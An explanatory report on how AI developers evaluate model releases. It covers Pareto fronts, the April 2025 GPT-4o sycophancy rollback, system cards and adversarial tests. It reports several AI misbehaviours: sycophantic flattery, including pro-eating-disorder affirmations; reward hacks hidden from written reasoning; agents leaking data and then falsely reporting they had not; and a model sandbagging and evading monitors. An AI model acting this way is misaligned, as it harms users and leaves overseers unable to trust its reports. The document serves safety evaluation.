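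true failure rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If a classifier detects 86 percent of harmful responses, wrongly flags 14 percent of harmless ones and flags 20 percent of responses overall, the estimated failure rate is (0.20 − 0.14)/(0.86 − 0.14), or about 8 percent. This correction works only if the classifier's error rates apply to the model under test. Training can change those rates by favoring harmful responses that the classifier misses, so people need to label a new sample of the trained model's responses, including some that the classifier did not flag.

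## Evidence from deployed systems

Developers rarely publish Pareto fronts for the models they release, so most evidence from deployed systems concerns the broader inference that a new model is good enough to release if it scores better on whatever its developer measures. Companies rely on this inference whenever they replace one version of a model with another, and when a release goes wrong, they sometimes publicly explain why. These published cases overrepresent failures that users notice, because companies are more likely to investigate them.

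### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* uses for AI systems that single-mindedly pursue human approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

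OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

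An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.7, while signals based on user approval give them 0.2 and 0.9. If the approval signals have a share w of the total weight, the combined scores are

Candid: 1 − 0.8w

Flattering: 0.7 + 0.2w

Training favors the flattering answer over the candid one when w, the total weight on approval signals, is above 0.3. With one or two approval signals at 12 percent each, the candid answer stays ahead. A third brings the total to 36 percent, and training then favors the flattering answer.

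Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of abilities such as math and coding, and of the model's personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the existing model. The users who got the update seemed to like it.

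Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk internally and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its tests for new releases measured sycophancy. The company had to choose between the positive test results and the testers' vague doubts, and it launched the update. It later described this decision as "the wrong call".

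The missing test is only part of the explanation. The A/B test with users was not a fully independent check, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also introduced as a training signal. The model had therefore learned to produce the kind of response that scored well on that measure.

The ratings also covered too short a period, because a user can like every answer in a long conversation and still end up worse off. OpenAI concluded in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

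OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a rare harmful effect could have reached thousands of them.

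OpenAI then changed its launch rules so that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can block a release. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests mostly to track progress. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. Most importantly, it committed to blocking a launch on the basis of rough measurements or people's impressions, even if the A/B tests look good. This acts as a safety floor for qualities that nobody can yet score reliably. Its strictness depends on who makes the decision, but a numerical floor would not have helped in April because OpenAI had no sycophancy score.

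OpenAI did not publish the test scores, and results that "generally looked good" may have included some declines, so the case doesn't prove that the update dominated the previous model. It still shows that good automated scores and positive user reactions were not enough to identify a model that OpenAI itself considered unacceptable within days.

### A measure that improved while behavior got worse

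Adding an axis for the missing quality doesn't help if training can improve the measurement without improving the behavior. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe such a case at Google in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning.

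The shortcuts were reward hacks, which earn a high score without properly doing the task. For example, a model might write code that recognizes a test and returns the expected answer. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report on the model.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of hacking-related terms | Fell by 61% |
| Solution characteristics associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
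| Share of hacks that the model did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the researchers had plotted task performance against the absence of hacking-related terms, the 61 percent fall would have looked like a large improvement in honesty. If task performance had also improved, the final model would have dominated the earlier one. An axis based on the solutions themselves, or on the share of hacks the model did not mention, would have shown the opposite change.

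A rough calculation shows how misleading the first axis could be. If the model initially produced 100 hacks, it would have mentioned 89 and not mentioned 11. If the number of hacks then rose by 26 percent, as the solution characteristics did, the final model would have produced 126, of which it would have mentioned 80 and not mentioned 46. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about 10 percent. Hacking-related terms fell much more, possibly because the model also used fewer of them when it did disclose a hack.

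In a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model less open about hacking, but weaker evidence that it caused more hacking, because training on an imperfect reward can increase hacking on its own. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the percentages do not describe Gemini 4 Argon's behavior.

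The result is a form of over-optimization in which the model is rewarded on a measure that people would otherwise use to detect cheating. Google cites this result as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. If developers keep such a measure out of training, a fall in admitted hacks is more likely to mean that the model is hacking less.

### Agents that complete the task and leak the data

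A second axis can work well when researchers choose it in advance and measure what the model does. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes of agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email, calendars and databases. The 12 tasks imitated ordinary work, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or booking a flight, and none involved an attacker trying to steal data.

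The test covered two closed models, A and B, and an open-weight model, C. Each institute built its own test environment and ran every task ten times with each model. Another language model played the user and, with separate instructions, judged the full record of each run. It answered yes-or-no questions about correctness, such as whether the agent invited the right people to a meeting, and about safety, such as whether it sent confidential notes to outsiders.

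In one task, the agent had to write public help articles using customer support records and an internal wiki. In another, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices, which the agent was not allowed to disclose. The table gives the percentages of correctness and safety criteria met, in that order.

| Task and test environment | Model A | Model B | Model C |
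|---|---|---|---|
| Help articles, Korean environment | 100 / 58.3 | 100 / 96.7 | 83.3 / 59.3 |
| Late laptop, Singaporean environment | 100 / 43.3 | 96.7 / 100 | 100 / 46.7 |
| Late laptop, Korean environment | 93.3 / 58.3 | 86.7 / 100 | 98.3 / 56.7 |

Models A and B both scored perfectly for correctness on the help articles, so correctness alone could not separate them. B scored higher on safety, so it Pareto-dominates A, and ranking them requires no weights. But if the institutes had tested only A and C, both would have been on the Pareto front, even though each missed about four in ten safety criteria.

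The late laptop task is a clear example of an unacceptable model on a Pareto front. In the Singaporean environment, the front consists of models B and C. C is on it because it met slightly more of the correctness criteria than B, but none of C's ten runs met every safety criterion. In the Korean environment, all three models are on the front, including A, which C dominated in the Singaporean environment. Requiring at least nine in ten runs to meet every safety criterion would leave only B in both environments.

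The share of criteria met also makes the agents look safer than their individual runs were. On the Korean institute's six tasks, as run in the Singaporean environment, Baek and colleagues found that model A met 86.9 percent of the applicable safety criteria, but only 46.4 percent of its runs were fully safe. Each run had about six safety criteria. If a model meets each one 87 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of meeting all six is

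0.87⁶ ≈ 0.43

The researchers also had to avoid rewarding agents for doing nothing. If an agent never reached the risky step, such as sending an email that could leak information, they marked the related safety criteria as not applicable and excluded them from the safety percentage. They also report how often this happened, because an agent that seldom reaches the risky step can otherwise look safer than it is. For model C, 19.1 percent of the safety criteria on the Korean tasks were not applicable in the Korean environment.

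The full record showed failures that the agents' own reports would have hidden. In a refund task, one agent correctly noted that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags. It then included them in a message to the customer and reported that it had not revealed them.

The workplaces were simulated, and ten runs per task are too few to measure small differences. The two institutes also got noticeably different results. On the Singaporean tasks, model B completed 58.3 percent of its runs with no failures of either kind in one environment and 35.0 percent in the other. People checked a tenth of the records, but one language model alone scored the rest. Still, both environments showed the large difference in safety between model B and the other two models on the late laptop task.

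### How system cards report safety

Companies usually publish their own test results in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is unusual because it includes a Pareto chart, which plots how often a model handles harmful requests safely against how helpful it is on legitimate ones. Astra scores higher than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both measures, so it did not become safer only by refusing more often.

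The same card also reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes avoided detection while carrying out sabotage tasks. Astra can therefore be a Pareto improvement on the chart while being harder to supervise. If the chart had a third axis for ease of supervision, Astra would no longer dominate its predecessor.

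Less revealing reasoning could also affect other results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behavior. Astra probably did behave better, since it also did better on tests of staying within its authorized scope. But if the monitors rely partly on the written reasoning, they may also have missed more of Astra's misbehavior. OpenAI advises readers to consider its alignment results alongside the limits of monitoring and the model's ability to recognize some tests.

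The companies also report harmful answers in different ways. OpenAI gives the share of safe responses in each category of harm, using difficult conversations based on real use. It chose cases that its existing models handled poorly because those models already did too well on older, easier tests to show much progress. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, gives changes from the previous model, such as +0.10 percentage points on a test of text safety. Violation rates of 0.2 and 0.3 percent differ by this amount, and so do rates of 20.0 and 20.1 percent.

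OpenAI and Google also report over-refusal differently. OpenAI plots helpfulness on legitimate requests beside safety, while Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro describes unjustified refusals as low. Readers can see from a chart, but not from a general description, whether one model gave up helpfulness for safety.

Severity is harder to report. Google labels the change in text safety "non-egregious", which at least distinguishes it from a change in the worst responses. OpenAI mainly measures whether a response breaks its policies, so a mild violation counts as much as a severe one in the same category. It partly compensates with separate tests of dangerous situations, some of which involve long conversations about self-harm or violence where no single message reveals the user's intention. For users under 18, it reports results in six categories, including eating disorders and emotional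 reliance.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered usage policy violations and tests for reward hacking and, for the first time, included a detailed alignment assessment. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's later card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for two models. Mythos Preview hacked less often than any of its predecessors on coding problems that had no legitimate solution.

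| Test and instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding problems, no extra instruction | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding problems, told not to hack | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Impossible computer tasks, neutral instruction | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible computer tasks, told not to hack | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview is better in every row, so it dominates Opus 4.6 on these four measures. It still hacked one in five impossible coding problems after being explicitly told not to. The rate in ordinary work could be much lower, because most real tasks can be solved without hacking.

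### Adversarial tests

Adversarial tests in system cards are closer to a worst-case measure than the averages in research papers on Pareto fronts. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker talks to the model over several turns and adapts its strategy to the model's answers. The attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI also tests with held-out attackers that were not used in training.

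Even a model with an excellent average score is more likely to fail at least once as the number of attempts grows. Another set of tests measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of resisting all n attempts would be 0.9979ⁿ.

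| Number of attempts | Chance that the older model resists all of them | Chance that Astra resists all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.23% | 99.79% |
| 10 | 68% | 98% |
| 100 | 2% | 81% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 12% |

Astra is much better at every number of attempts, but a persistent attacker would probably still succeed. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers repeat what works and some attacks may never succeed, so the true figures could be higher or lower. The calculation only shows why a per-attempt average is a poor guide to the risk from someone who can keep trying.

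Other attacks succeed more often. In a post about Astra's development, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get forbidden help with hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. These figures count only the models' own refusals, and classifiers and other safeguards would stop some of the remaining requests.

### Thresholds that can block a release

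The most formal thresholds in these documents concern model capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets capability levels at which the company requires additional protection. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Because Astra reached this level, OpenAI added safeguards before releasing it, including monitoring of all external use in which the model operates tools.

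Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also assesses capability levels in areas such as biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The report has separate sections on jailbreaks, outside testing and the model's alignment. Anthropic likewise tested Claude Opus 4 under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Developers need both capability thresholds and floors on behavior because the two address different risks. The GPT-4o update caused trouble without giving the model any dangerous new ability, so a test for bioweapons or cyberattacks would not have stopped it. Conversely, a model can refuse every harmful request in a test and still need strict security because of what it could do if someone bypassed its refusals.

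OpenAI now requires a model like Astra to pass behavioral alignment tests before staff can use it, and restricts access at first even if it passes. The company paused work that did not comply with its new safeguards. Such a rule is stronger evidence of caution than a good score alone, because staff cannot use a model that fails.

### What the cards leave out

It is still hard to tell from these documents how often an ordinary user will get a harmful answer. OpenAI explains that the error rates on its difficult conversations do not represent typical use, and the same is true of its tests for teenagers. Difficult prompts are better for comparing models, because two good models might both score above 99.9 percent on ordinary ones. But a person deciding whether a product is acceptable also needs to know the failure rate in ordinary use. Companies could estimate it by checking a random sample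 of real conversations, then publish the number of failures, the sample size and the severity of the worst cases.

OpenAI tests the model on difficult conversations to make sure that it meets the company's "safety bar", but the description of those tests also omits the score required to pass. Readers can see that Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how bad a result would have had to be to delay the release. A company might reasonably keep some details secret if they would help attackers, but it is harder to see how publishing the highest acceptable rate of harmful answers would help them.

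The scores also measure different things from one document to the next. OpenAI tests the model without the finished product's safeguards, which reveals weaknesses the safeguards might hide but makes the product look less safe than it is. It also warns against comparing most scores with those in its older cards, because its policies, prompts and graders change. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable, since each company chooses its own tests.

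Comparing each model only with its predecessor could also hide a gradual decline, like the one that MOPO's moving floors permit. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists four versions of Gemini Flash, from 3.5 to 3.8, with cards published or updated between May and September 2026. If each version could be 0.1 percentage points worse than the last, ten releases could add one percentage point to the failure rate. An occasional comparison with a much older version on the same prompts would reveal the change.

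*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examines cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, argues that an outside reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behavior to a safety claim, and from there to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Where a step is missing, the reader is left with "a summary of institutional judgement". OpenAI supplied such a step for its GPT-4o update by explaining which results had favored the launch, which doubts it had overruled and why. However, it published this explanation a week after the release, when that version was no longer in use.
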